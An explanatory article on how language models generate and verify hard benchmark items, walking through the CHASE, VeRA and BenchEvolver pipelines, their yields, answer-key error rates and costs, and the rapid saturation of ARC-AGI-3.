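# Generating hard benchmarks for language models: generator and verifier pipelines, their yield and their cost

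## What is a generated hard benchmark, and why build one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a way of grading the answers, that researchers use to compare language models. Until recently, people such as exam setters, mathematicians, programmers and paid annotators wrote nearly all benchmark questions. In a generated benchmark, a language model writes the questions, and other models or programs usually check them before anyone relies on the scores. A generated hard benchmark is meant to contain questions that the best current models often get wrong, including, in the more ambitious projects, the model that wrote them.

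An item is a test question together with whatever the grader needs. The simplest kind is a question and an answer key, such as "What is 17 × 23?" and 391. Programming items have more parts. *BenchEvolver* (2026), which describes a system for turning old programming problems into harder ones, represents an item as I = (S, C, T, E), where S is the problem statement in ordinary language, C is a reference program that solves it, T is a hidden test suite, and E is the harness, the software that runs a submitted program against the tests. A submission succeeds only if it passes every hidden test. The test suite is therefore the answer key, and it can be wrong in more ways than a number can. For example, the tests may contradict the statement or require something the statement leaves unspecified.

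An item is valid if its question has a defensible answer and the answer key agrees with it. An item's difficulty for a model is measured by its pass rate, the share of the model's repeated attempts that are marked correct. A low pass rate means the item is hard for that model, provided the item is valid. But a benchmark on which every model scores 2% is no better for ranking them than one on which every model scores 98%. Ranking requires separation, which means scores far enough apart to reflect real differences between models. On 100 items, a score of 97% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so another model may score 98% just by chance, and a single wrong key can reverse the order of the two.

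A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. LiveCodeBench, a widely used collection of competitive-programming problems, is more or less saturated. *BenchEvolver* reports that frontier models now solve over 99% of its easy problems at the first attempt, and over 90% on average across difficulty levels.

### How fast a benchmark wears out

Despite careful design, ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved for frontier models in about half a year. Its items are small turn-based games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to work out how to win from the consequences of each move. An in-house studio designed the games, colleagues and then outside testers played them, and scripts tried up to a million random moves to confirm that nobody could get past the tutorial levels by luck.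 *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that, at the launch in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored below 1%.

That still held in May, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September and 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

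The top scores depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups the foundation uses to run the games. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it selects. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

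Whether a benchmark is saturated depends partly on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 is saturated with the adapter, where the six highest entries on the foundation's results page lie between 96.37% and 100%, too close together to show much about which model is better. The standard setup still separates the models. Faisal gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon, and the leader there is not the leader with the adapter. Few people expect scores on the standard setup to stay below saturation for long, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the comment "arc-agi-3 is dead", and the foundation is aiming to launch a successor in the first quarter of 2027. The first version of the test, by comparison, stayed hard from 2019 to 2024.

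The foundation suspects that generated puzzles helped make the two earlier versions less useful as tests. A developer can have a model generate more puzzles of the same type and solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, train on the reasoning, and repeat the process millions of times. As evidence, the foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the ARC numbering of colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) while solving a puzzle, although the prompt never mentioned it. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 was trained on ARC puzzles, but weak evidence that anyone had generated them by the million. The loop is feasible, however, and a benchmark builder can use a very similar one to produce new tests.

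The main reason to generate a hard benchmark is that writing one by hand is slow and expensive. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, estimate that a professional mathematician typically spends days on one competition problem. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, say that some tasks, such as reasoning over many thousands of words of text, are impractical for people to write at all. If a generated benchmark's questions leak into training data, the builder can also run the pipeline again to produce new ones.

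### A question that its own author cannot answer

If a model writes a question and then works out the answer, the question is one that the model can solve, which is a problem when the goal is a hard benchmark. Patel and colleagues make this problem the starting point of their method. Suppose a model solves problems of some kind with probability p. If it produces the answer key by solving the problem, the key is also right with probability p. At p = 0.9 most of the keys are right but the questions are easy, while at p = 0.2 the questions are hard but four in five keys are wrong.

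Asking the model many times and taking its most common answer helps only when that answer is right, and on hard problems it often isn't. Cheng and colleagues argue that any labels based on agreement between models are least reliable on hard problems, which are the ones a new benchmark needs. A stronger model could supply the answer keys for testing weaker models, but no stronger model is available for testing the strongest one.

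The ways out all cut the tie between knowing the answer and solving the finished question.

- **Hide a known answer.** The model starts with a question and its answer, then scatters the parts of the answer through long documents full of similar but irrelevant material, as in CHASE, the framework of Patel and colleagues.
- **Compose easy steps.** The model chains together steps that it can do reliably one at a time, until the chain is long enough for a solver to slip somewhere.
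- **Build from the solution.** The model first alters a working program so that it does something harder, and only then writes the problem which that program solves, as in *BenchEvolver*.
- **Check by running code.** The model writes a short program that computes the answer for any numbers put into a question template, as in *VeRA*, where "Alice has n apples and gives k to Bob" comes with code that returns n − k.

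Most of these rely on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Factoring is the standard example. To find the prime factors of 8,051 by hand, someone might divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until they reach the twenty-third prime, 83. Checking the proposed answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Writing the question is just as easy, since the author picks two primes, multiplies them and publishes the product. With longer primes the multiplication stays quick while the search becomes enormous, so an author can pose factoring problems far too hard for it to solve.

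A checker can also pass an item with a wrong answer key if the error is in something it doesn't test. Suppose the author in the example picks 91 and 97, believing both to be prime. Their product is 8,827, but the key is wrong because 91 = 7 × 13. A checker that only multiplies will pass this item, and a model that correctly answers 7, 13 and 97 will be marked wrong.

The gap in difficulty between solving a problem and checking a solution depends on the subject. Running a program against tests is easy, but judging whether a long argument in law or history holds together may take about as much skill as writing it. Pipeline designers therefore try to make checking easier. In *VeRA*, the model judges the harder problem with access to the original problem's solution and the logic of the program that computes the answer. Cheng and colleagues consider this much easier than solving the harder problem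 from scratch.

### Why evaluation is stricter than training

Developers had been training models on model-written problems for years before anyone seriously tried to test models on them. The same data can't serve as a benchmark because a large share of it is wrong. Patel and colleagues point out that such data can still be useful for training. Each example changes the model only slightly, and enough sound examples can outweigh the faulty ones. In a benchmark, however, every wrong answer key is counted as an error by the model.

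If five of a benchmark's 100 items have wrong answer keys, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%, and the missing five points look like a weakness. Wrong keys distort the results more as models improve. A model that fails 40% of the valid items records 38 real failures and five false ones, which is tolerable. A model that fails 2% of them records about two real failures and five false ones, so most of its recorded failures come from wrong keys. Human authors make such mistakes too. Cheng and colleagues looked for them in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They treated problems that both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed as a rough sign of ambiguous questions or wrong keys, and these made up 2.12% of the set.

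### From adversarial collection to pipelines

Researchers were using models' failures to find hard questions before the current language models existed. *HellaSwag* (Zellers et al., 2019) used a language model to write false endings for everyday scenes and kept the ones that a classifier could not tell from the real endings. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie et al., 2020) used human writers instead. Annotators wrote examples that a model misjudged, other annotators confirmed the labels, and the researchers then trained a stronger model and began another round.

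In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had models write whole questions, producing 154 datasets. Human raters agreed with most of the labels. The questions mostly probed a model's inclinations, such as whether it repeats a user's political views, so there was nothing difficult to solve and the puzzle of the self-written question hardly came up. Xu and colleagues (2023) then made difficulty the aim in *WizardLM*. They introduced Evol-Instruct, a method for generating training data in which a model repeatedly rewrites an instruction to make it more complicated. When Patel and colleagues tried Evol-Instruct as a source of test questions, the results contained significant errors and were easier for models than the items from their own method.

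Pipelines that aim to make evaluation problems both hard and correct, such as CHASE, *VeRA* and *BenchEvolver*, date mainly from 2025 and 2026. They differ considerably, even in their terminology. In *VeRA* the "generator" and "verifier" are small programs that a model has written, whereas in CHASE both are language models.

### A small pipeline

An invented example illustrates the terms. A team wants hard arithmetic problems and starts with an existing problem, called the seed: "A bakery bakes 12 loaves an hour. How many does it bake in five hours?" The generator, the model that writes the problems, adds a step: "The bakery sells a third of those loaves to a café. How many are left?" It keeps adding steps until the problem has twenty. The result is a candidate, an item that has not yet been accepted.

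The verifier is the model, program or person that decides whether a candidate is valid. In this example it is a second model, which sees one step at a time with the previous result filled in (60 loaves, a third sold, how many left?) and must get the same number as the generator. Each check is easy, but the whole problem is hard because a solver must get all twenty steps right. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of doing so.

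In the next step, the failure screen, a target model attempts each surviving candidate several times, and the team keeps only those with a low pass rate. The target model is the model whose failures are used to measure difficulty. Suppose the team starts with 200 candidates, the verifier discards 80, and the failure screen removes another 90, leaving 30 accepted items. The yield, which is accepted items divided by candidates, is 15% if all candidates are counted and 25% if only those that passed the verifier are, so a yield is hard to interpret without knowing which candidates were counted. If the whole run cost $300, the cost per accepted item is $10, although each candidate cost only $1.50.

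Some of the 80 discarded candidates were probably valid. These false rejections only waste money, unless the verifier tends to reject the hardest valid problems. False acceptances, which are invalid candidates that the verifier passes, are worse because the failure screen is unlikely to remove them. If an item's answer key is wrong, a target model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the item looks hard.

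## How does a generator-verifier pipeline make a hard item?

CHASE (CHallenging AI with Synthetic Evaluations) is the clearest documented case of a generator-verifier pipeline. Patel and colleagues released it in February 2025 with three benchmarks, the prompts that produced them, and examples of items that went wrong. CHASE-QA consists of questions about collections of documents, CHASE-CODE of programming tasks inside a larger body of code, and CHASE-MATH of school arithmetic problems. The models it used are now old, but each step is simple enough to follow in detail.

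CHASE makes its items hard by hiding a known answer in a long text or by chaining easy steps. Patel and colleagues call this working bottom-up. The answer key either stays the same or changes by one easy step at a time, so in principle the question can become much harder while the key remains about as reliable.

CHASE also splits the work into small tasks. A model writes the question in one call and the documents in another, and a separate model checks the results along the way. Judging whether one sentence helps to answer one question is far easier than judging a finished item with eleven documents, so even a fairly weak model might do it well enough. In CHASE-QA, the generator is OpenAI's GPT-4o and the verifier is GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

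### Hiding an answer in documents

A CHASE-QA item starts with a scenario: a person and a collection of documents that the person might search. GPT-4o writes new scenarios from five handwritten examples, and its own scenarios later serve as examples. In one scenario, a graduate student in New York searches the laws on renting and subletting.

For each scenario, GPT-4o writes two questions that the person might ask, such as how to refuse a rent increase. It also writes the answer as a list of three to six specific points and plans at least three documents, assigning each point to one of them. Because the answer is written before the documents, no model has to find it by reading them.

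GPT-4o then writes four decoy questions that resemble the original, each with its own answer and its own planned documents. For the student, one decoy is how to raise the rent on an apartment that one is subletting. The decoys make the item harder, but if a point from a decoy's answer also helps with the original question, the answer key is incomplete, and a model that reports the point may be marked wrong for including it. To prevent this, the pipeline gives GPT-4o-mini the original question with one decoy point at a time and drops any point that GPT-4o-mini judges even partly relevant.

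GPT-4o then writes the documents, with instructions to make each at least 700 words long, surround the points that matter with ten to twelve unrelated ones, and leave out a summary at the end. GPT-4o-mini checks whether each document contains major relevant points that are missing from the key, and whether the key's points appear in a form that helps answer the question.

On average, a finished item has 3.6 answer points spread over 3.3 documents, plus 7.7 irrelevant documents. The text totals about 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Four decoy questions with at least three documents each should have produced at least twelve irrelevant documents, so many of the decoy documents seem to have been dropped, perhaps at the relevance check. Patel and colleagues don't report how many.

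To answer such a question, the solver has to read everything, collect every point and leave out the decoys, but doesn't need to make any clever inference. One item asks about the regulations and financial support for starting a cheese-making business in Vermont. The answer key has five points, and the decoys include a licence for a microbrewery in New York. Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro found three of the five points but missed a loan programme and an equipment grant, so it failed the item.

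Adding irrelevant documents is a separate way to make an item harder, and it requires no new answer key. Patel and colleagues took 100 items and added documents from other items. Scores fell steadily as the text grew, and the best score dropped from about 63% to about 55% at 30,000 tokens. When they extended the code benchmark beyond 50,000 tokens in the same way, some models' performance fell by as much as 70%.

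### Hiding functions in a repository

In CHASE-CODE, the solver gets a code repository and a description of a new function to write. Some functions in the repository already do parts of the work, but the description doesn't name them, so the solver has to find them. GPT-4o-mini is the generator, and Gemini-1.5-Flash, a small model from Google, is the verifier.

GPT-4o-mini first writes helper functions, starting from three handwritten examples. Gemini-1.5-Flash then writes a short program that calls each helper with sample inputs, and any helper that crashes is discarded. Patel and colleagues collected 500 working helpers in each of two domains, algorithms (such as operations on graphs and arrays) and data pre-processing (such as cleaning tables and text).

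GPT-4o-mini then receives ten random helpers and writes six to eight objectives, followed by a function that meets them. The function must call four to six of the helpers and add some logic of its own. The objectives become the problem statement, and the function becomes the reference answer. *BenchEvolver* instead changes the program first and then describes it.

The pipeline then runs two checks for different faults. In one, GPT-4o-mini is given the answer function and writes a test program that sets up sample inputs, works out the expected result with fresh code and compares it with what the function returns. The pipeline runs this program and keeps the example only if the function passes. It allows up to ten attempts at a test, which helps when the test is broken but also gives a faulty function up to ten chances to pass a test that shares its fault. The prompt for this step doesn't include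 the problem statement, so a pass can't show that the function solves the stated problem.

To check the statement, the pipeline gives it to Gemini-1.5-Flash with only the relevant helpers, and Gemini writes its own function. If that function behaves like the reference answer on the test code, the statement evidently contains enough information to determine the answer. The pipeline then hides the relevant helpers among 100 irrelevant functions in a repository of about 17,000 tokens.

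This check gives a rough measure of how much difficulty the hiding adds. Gemini-1.5-Flash had written an equivalent function for every item when it saw only the relevant helpers, but it solved 28.6% of the items when given the full repository. Some of the drop is due to chance, since a model that passes once may fail on a second attempt, and some is due to a later filter that removed some of the easier items. Still, a drop this large is hard to explain without the hundred extra functions.

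In one published example from such a repository, Gemini-1.5-Pro had to compute distances for the "interesting cells" of a grid. The right helper was `high_value_coordinates`, but the model called another function in the repository, `find_interesting_cells`, and got the item wrong although most of its other code was correct.

### Chaining word problems

CHASE-MATH takes its seeds from the test sets of GSM8K and SVAMP, another collection of school word problems. GPT-4o-mini is again the generator, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B are the verifiers.

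Patel and colleagues illustrate the method with a seed whose answer is that Jack has 4 pens. Suppose the seed is "Jack had 7 pens and gave 3 to a friend. How many does he have now?" GPT-4o-mini separates the context from the question and turns the answer into a sentence, "Jack has 4 pens." It then continues the story by one operation without mentioning the 4, asking how many pens Jill has if she has three times as many as Jack has now. The new answer is 3 × 4 = 12.

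The pipeline joins the two contexts and keeps only the new question, giving "Jack had 7 pens and gave 3 to a friend. Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now. How many pens does Jill have?" The number 4 no longer appears in the text, so the solver has to work it out. The combined problem is the seed for the next round, where the new question could be how many boxes of six Jill's pens fill, making the answer 2.

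In general, if round *i* adds a context *cᵢ*, a question *qᵢ* and an answer *aᵢ*, then after *j* rounds the problem consists of the contexts *c₀, c₁, …, cⱼ* in order, followed by only the last question, *qⱼ*, and its answer is *aⱼ*. The reasoning depth is *j* + 1, so the version with boxes has depth 3. CHASE-MATH allows depths from 2 to 8, and the average is 3.5.

Each verifier solves only the new link. If either one's answer differs from GPT-4o-mini's, the pipeline discards the link and tries again from the last good version. The links are about as hard as ordinary GSM8K problems, on which the three models score between 86% and 95%, so agreement among them is decent evidence that a link is right. The pipeline also discards correct links that a verifier gets wrong. Both verifiers therefore solved every link in the benchmark, yet Gemini-1.5-Flash solved only 56.6% of the finished problems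 and Llama-3.1-70B solved 53.4%.

In one long item, Harry slept 9 hours and James slept two-thirds as long, so Harry slept 3 hours more. They jog for four times that difference, or 12 hours, in 4 sessions of 3 hours each. Lengthening the sessions to 4 hours reduces their number to 3, and doubling that number gives 6. The last step adds one rest session for every third of the jogging sessions in the regimen, and the question is how many jogging sessions go with 4 rest sessions. A third of 6 is 2, so the correct answer is 4 × 2 = 8. Gemini-1.5-Pro correctly reached the 6 sessions, but then applied the final rule as one rest session for every three jogging sessions and answered 12.

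The answer key uses the better interpretation of that last rule, but the sentence needs a charitable reading. Another published item is more doubtful. James runs 30 metres per sprint, two sprints a day on three days of a recovery week, and then runs "double the distance he covered during his recovery week for each day" of the following week. The key doubles the weekly total of 180 metres to get 360 metres a day. Gemini-1.5-Pro doubled the daily distance of 60 metres to get 120. Patel and colleagues list this as a model error, but many people would probably interpret the sentence in the way that gives 120.

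The same item shows that the stated depth can exaggerate how much reasoning a problem needs. The seed question is how far James runs in a normal week (540 metres). The next link compares this with the recovery week, but later links use only the recovery week's distance. The 540 therefore doesn't affect the final answer, and the solver can ignore the opening of the problem.

### How many candidates survived

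A pipeline can lose a candidate item because a check rejects it or because GPT-4o-mini solves it. At the end of each pipeline, Patel and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini attempt the surviving items and discarded a random subset of those it solved. This is a failure screen, but a softer one than keeping only the items the model fails.

| Benchmark | Starting point | Left after the checks | Left after the failure screen |
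|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE-QA | 1,000 question-answer pairs | 1,000 (no loss reported) | 671 |
| CHASE-CODE, algorithms | 1,000 drafts | 290 | 250 |
| CHASE-CODE, data pre-processing | 1,000 drafts | 300 | 250 |
| CHASE-MATH | about 2,300 seeds | about 1,500 | 500 |

The document items started as 500 scenarios with two questions each, which made 1,000 items. The checks seem to have mostly removed faulty parts of items, such as a decoy point that was actually relevant, rather than whole items. GPT-4o-mini then attempted each item twice, and the pipeline dropped a random half of the items it got right both times. This removed 329 items, so GPT-4o-mini must have got about 660 of the 1,000 right both times.

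The checks removed most of the code pipeline's candidates. Out of 1,000 drafts per domain, about 700 either never got a passing test or failed the check on the statement. Patel and colleagues used small models because much of the generated code crashed or did the wrong thing, so they needed many attempts. The failure screen then removed 40 algorithm items and 50 data items, about half of those that GPT-4o-mini had solved. The yield from drafts to accepted items is 25%. It would be lower if the count included the helpers that failed to run, but their number is unknown.

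The yield in mathematics depends heavily on whether it is measured from seeds, attempts or checked problems. The pipeline tried to extend each of the 2,300 seeds 15 times and went through the whole process three times, which allows for up to about 103,500 attempts. These produced around 1,500 problems that passed the checks. Patel and colleagues then discarded roughly three-quarters of the problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve, which left 500. That is 22% of the seeds, 33% of the problems that passed the checks, or about one problem for every 200 attempts.

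These numbers also give an estimate of how hard the items were for GPT-4o-mini before the screen. In code, it had solved only about 30% of them, so the construction itself made them hard. The chained arithmetic was still fairly easy. If the 1,000 discarded problems were three-quarters of those it solved, it had solved almost 90%. Working back from its final score of 48.4% gives about 83%. It scored 94.2% on GSM8K, so chaining had lowered its score by between 5 and 11 points, and most of the remaining drop to 48.4% came from discarding problems it could solve.

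### What the models scored

Patel and colleagues tested 15 models. The table shows seven of them, with their scores on two older handwritten benchmarks for comparison. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

| Model | CHASE-QA | CHASE-CODE | CHASE-MATH | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 63.2% | 38.2% | 65.4% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 24.6% | 59.8% | 90.2% | 96.1% |
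| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 36.1% | 22.4% | 64.2% | 92.0% | 96.4% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 55.1% | 28.6% | 56.6% | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 18.8% | 48.4% | 86.6% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 15.6% | 53.4% | 80.5% | 95.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 34.1% | 5.0% | 59.6% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

Gemini-1.5-Pro scored highest on all three benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote the document questions and their answers but got only 55.3% of them right when it had to find the answers in the text, which is the result the bottom-up method is meant to produce. GPT-4o-mini also did poorly on the code and arithmetic it had written, but those scores are less informative because the failure screen had removed items it could solve.

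The benchmarks distinguished between models that scored similarly elsewhere. Mistral Large 2 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored almost the same on HumanEval, but on CHASE-CODE Mistral Large 2 scored 5.0% and Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 22.4%. The gap may have more to do with handling 17,000 tokens of text than with programming, but the two skills are hard to separate in a task where the main difficulty is finding the right function.

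The arithmetic problems have a numerical key and the coding problems have a test program, but CHASE-QA answers are lists of points in ordinary language, so GPT-4o compared them with the key. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every point in the key and nothing irrelevant. On 100 answers from Gemini-1.5-Pro, half of which GPT-4o had marked correct, GPT-4o's grades matched the majority of three human judges 91 times.

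Under a more lenient measure, which requires only that an answer contain every point in the key, Claude-3.5-Sonnet's score rises from 36.1% to 49.0%, while Gemini-1.5-Pro's rises only from 63.2% to 68.6%. Much of Claude's apparent weakness on CHASE-QA therefore came from including too much in its answers, which some users would mind less than a missing point.

For the arithmetic problems, Patel and colleagues also tried a new prompt to help the models deal with the format. It told them to work through the problem one sentence at a time and gave eight long worked examples. Gemini-1.5-Pro's score rose from 65.4% to 69.2%, GPT-4o's from 59.8% to 61.4% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 53.4% to 56.8%. The models' trouble with long chains, or with the wording of the problems, mostly remained.

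Training on similar problems raised three small models' scores on CHASE-MATH by only 1.4 to 4.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B, acting as both generator and verifier, produced the roughly 10,000 training problems with the benchmark's own pipeline. The small gains are mildly reassuring for anyone who publishes a pipeline with its benchmark, though a strong developer would use a much better generator and far more data.

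All of these scores are out of date, and nobody appears to have published CHASE scores for the models of 2026. Patel and colleagues presented a later version at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Its abstract gives the leading models scores of 40–70%, compared with 40–60% in the first version, but doesn't name the models. At the NeurIPS conference the same year, they wrote of "severe vulnerabilities" in leading models, but the abstract gives no figures.

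*Scheherazade* chains GSM8K problems by logical conditions, a method similar to CHASE-MATH's. The performance of three leading models declined sharply after only a few links, but o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, maintained its performance. Judging by this indirect evidence, chains of three or four school problems are unlikely to be difficult for current models, and a new CHASE-MATH would need longer chains or harder links.

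### Is the pipeline better than simply asking?

Patel and colleagues compared CHASE with asking a model directly for test questions. For questions about documents, they showed GPT-4o examples from CHASE-QA and asked for new ones. For arithmetic problems, they started from GSM8K and adapted Evol-Instruct, the rewriting method from *WizardLM*. They generated 100 examples of each kind and discarded solved problems in the same proportion as for CHASE.

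The researchers read the 100 arithmetic problems and found errors in 34, such as ambiguous text or a wrong answer. They didn't check the document questions by hand, but thought many of them were very likely wrong too. The problems were also easier.

| Model | Documents, direct request | CHASE-QA | Arithmetic, direct request | CHASE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 81% | 63.2% | 85.7% | 65.4% |
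| GPT-4o | 78% | 55.3% | 88.9% | 59.8% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 73% | 36.1% | 82.5% | 64.2% |

The discarding was the same in both cases, so it alone can't explain the gap. The chaining must have made some difference, though the failure screen can turn a small difference into a large one.

The reported scores reach almost 90%, which is too high if a third of the arithmetic problems had faulty questions or keys. The scores also aren't whole percentages, so they can't come from a single attempt at each of 100 problems. All three match a set of 63 problems, with 54, 56 and 52 correct answers. Patel and colleagues may have left out most of the faulty problems before scoring, which would make the comparison of difficulty fairer, but they don't mention doing so.

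### Errors that got through

Patel and colleagues read 100 items from each finished benchmark and found 6 errors in CHASE-QA, 3 in CHASE-CODE and 7 in CHASE-MATH. For code, they checked whether the answer function tries to do what the problem statement asks, but not whether the test program has faults, so the 3% error rate probably leaves out some faults that could make a correct submission fail.

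They consider these rates low enough for evaluation. That is fair for the models of early 2025, since even the best one failed more than a third of each benchmark. But if correct answers to faulty items are always marked wrong, the 7 errors in 100 items would account for about a fifth of Gemini-1.5-Pro's failures on CHASE-MATH, and the highest meaningful score would be about 93%. The sample of 100 is also small, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

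In CHASE-QA, the typical error is an incomplete answer key. One question asks which new semiconductor materials people are exploring for processors, and which startups have raised money to develop them. GPT-4o wrote a document that also discussed graphene semiconductors, which the key didn't mention. GPT-4o-mini was supposed to catch such additions but missed this one. A model that reads the document carefully and lists graphene may therefore be marked wrong because the key omits it.

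In the published CHASE-MATH error, three people share 120 crabs equally, 40 each, and then invite five friends to another feast. The last step multiplies each person's share by 3, and the answer key is 120. Patel and colleagues count this as wrong because the reasoning ignores the five friends. With the 40 filled in, the last link on its own is little more than 40 × 3, so it isn't surprising that both verifiers agreed with the key. Checking a single link can easily miss mistakes in how it fits the rest of the story.

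Chaining compounds errors in the answer key just as it compounds the solver's errors. An average depth of 3.5 means 2.5 added links. If the 7% of faulty items came only from these links, and the errors were independent, each link would be faulty about 3% of the time. At the maximum depth of 8, with seven added links, about 18% of the keys would then be wrong. The real relationship is surely messier, but a builder who lengthens the chains to challenge a stronger model also needs better checks.

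Patel and colleagues suggest using several stronger models for each check. For arithmetic, they also suggest having models not involved in generation solve the finished problems. An item is kept if at least two of these models get the answer in the key and the rest don't agree on some other answer. If most of them agree on a different answer, the item is discarded, and if they all disagree, a person reviews it. They report that filters of this kind worked well at removing wrong items. The drawback is that a person now has to inspect the items no model solves, which are the ones a hard benchmark most needs.

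### Cost and effort

Patel and colleagues estimate that CHASE-QA cost $100 to create, CHASE-CODE $150 and CHASE-MATH $40, or about 15, 30 and 8 cents per accepted item. These estimates cover API charges. The team ran Llama-3.1-70B on its own computers, so the CHASE-MATH figure leaves out part of the cost of checking. Human judges who marked answers to CHASE-QA received 50 cents per answer, more than the estimated cost of making an item.

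The three pipelines would take 40, 55 and 200 hours if run one process at a time. Arithmetic has the cheapest items but the longest running time, presumably because so many continuations fail. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that each item takes many calls to the generator and even more to the verifier, and that most of the intermediate material is discarded, so the benchmarks are small. They also acknowledge that some correct items use unnatural or confusing language, and that nobody read every item.

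Designing the pipelines probably cost more than generating the benchmarks. Each new kind of task needs its own sequence of steps, prompts and checks, and Patel and colleagues found that getting a pipeline to work takes repeated trial and error. They put the combined cost of the background experiments for the design and the paper's other experiments at over $1,000, compared with $290 for generating all three benchmarks.

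## What is gained by writing the solution before the question?

In a question-first pipeline, a model writes a new problem and then works out the answer. The problem is often ambiguous. For example, the model might write, "Keep replacing two equal neighbouring numbers with their sum, and print the final list." For the list 1, 1, 1, the answer is 2, 1 if the solver starts from the left and 1, 2 if it starts from the right. A model that solves its own problem will probably start from the left every time, so its answers agree and it doesn't notice the ambiguity. *BenchEvolver* gives such hidden assumptions as a reason not to start with the question when the same model proposes and checks the problem.

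According to the *BenchEvolver* project page, question-first pipelines also tend to produce old problems in disguise. A model asked to write a harder problem may lengthen the story, enlarge the numbers or complicate the input format, but the old method still solves the problem.

If the pipeline starts with a program that runs, the program's output is the answer key, and no model has to predict it. The model that writes the program doesn't have to discover a method either, because it chooses the method first and then looks for a question that the program answers. Similarly, someone who multiplies two primes never has to factor the product. The code also settles details that a question could leave ambiguous. For example, a program that merges equal neighbours has to start from one side or the other, so the model that writes the question can read the rule in the code and state it. The main remaining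 risk is that the question omits or misdescribes something the program does.

### Changing the program first

*BenchEvolver*, published in June 2026, starts from a problem that models already solve, together with its reference program C. A model changes C into a new program C′ and then derives a new statement S′ and test suite T′ from it:

C → C′ → (S′, C′, T′, E)

The harness E stays the same.

The instructions call for a "dominant algorithmic lift" in the new program, meaning one main change of method that makes the old program insufficient, such as a faster algorithm or a different way of storing the data. A new program that only adds work does not qualify. The model must also explain why the old program fails.

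A separate prompt tells the model to write the statement, treating the code as the authority. The statement must list the inputs in the same order as the code, spell out any rule for breaking ties, and give no hint of the method. The model then writes a program that generates test inputs: five small, five medium, five large and three meant to defeat slow solutions. The system runs C′ on these inputs and stores the outputs as the answer key. If an input is illegal, C′ still produces an output and the system adds it to the key, which the prompt warns "silently corrupts the benchmark".

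To check the candidate, the system compares the sample outputs of C′ with two other sets of answers. One set comes from a brute-force program, a slow but simple program that tries every possibility, which a model writes from the statement alone. The other comes from a model that also sees only the statement and works out the outputs without running any code. If all three sets agree, the candidate passes. Otherwise the system tries to repair the part that looks wrong, and gives up after three repairs.

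The brute-force program also runs on the hidden tests. It may time out on large inputs, and the system doesn't count that against the candidate. A reference program that goes wrong only on large inputs could therefore pass.

Next, the system measures difficulty by giving each target model four attempts. It sorts pass rates into difficulty levels and accepts a candidate only if it is at least one level harder than the seed and no easier than the problem it came from. A judge model removes near-duplicates and problems that are hard only because of confusing wording or odd formats. An accepted problem becomes the starting point for the next round. A seed gets at most ten rounds and three accepted problems, and the system moves on after four failures in a row.

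The memory consists of records that the system adds to later prompts. For each seed, it lists which candidates the system accepted or rejected and why, along with the mistakes the target models made. A shared record lists ideas that have worked for other seeds. A candidate that reuses one of those ideas has to produce a larger gain in difficulty, which makes the system less likely to apply the same trick to every problem.

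### From addition to XOR

One of the seeds, Copy Arrays, gives a list of numbers and a lower and upper limit for each position. The task is to count the lists that stay within the limits and have the same differences between neighbours as the original. Every valid copy adds the same number *d* to every entry of the original. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the limits are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, each position allows *d* = 0 or 1, so the answer is 2. In general, each position allows an unbroken range of values for *d*, and the solver only has to find where the ranges overlap.

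The new problem replaces differences with XOR. This operation compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ, so 3 XOR 4 is 011 XOR 100 = 111, or 7. Neighbours in the copy must now have the same XOR as neighbours in the original. The first number *x* still determines the whole copy, because position *i* must contain

copy[*i*] = *x* XOR *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* = original[*i*] XOR original[0].

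With the same list and limits, the values of *pᵢ* are 0, 3, 2 and 5. The first position allows *x* = 1 or 2, the second 0 or 1, the third 1 or 6, and the fourth 0 or 1. Only *x* = 1 satisfies them all, so the answer is 1.

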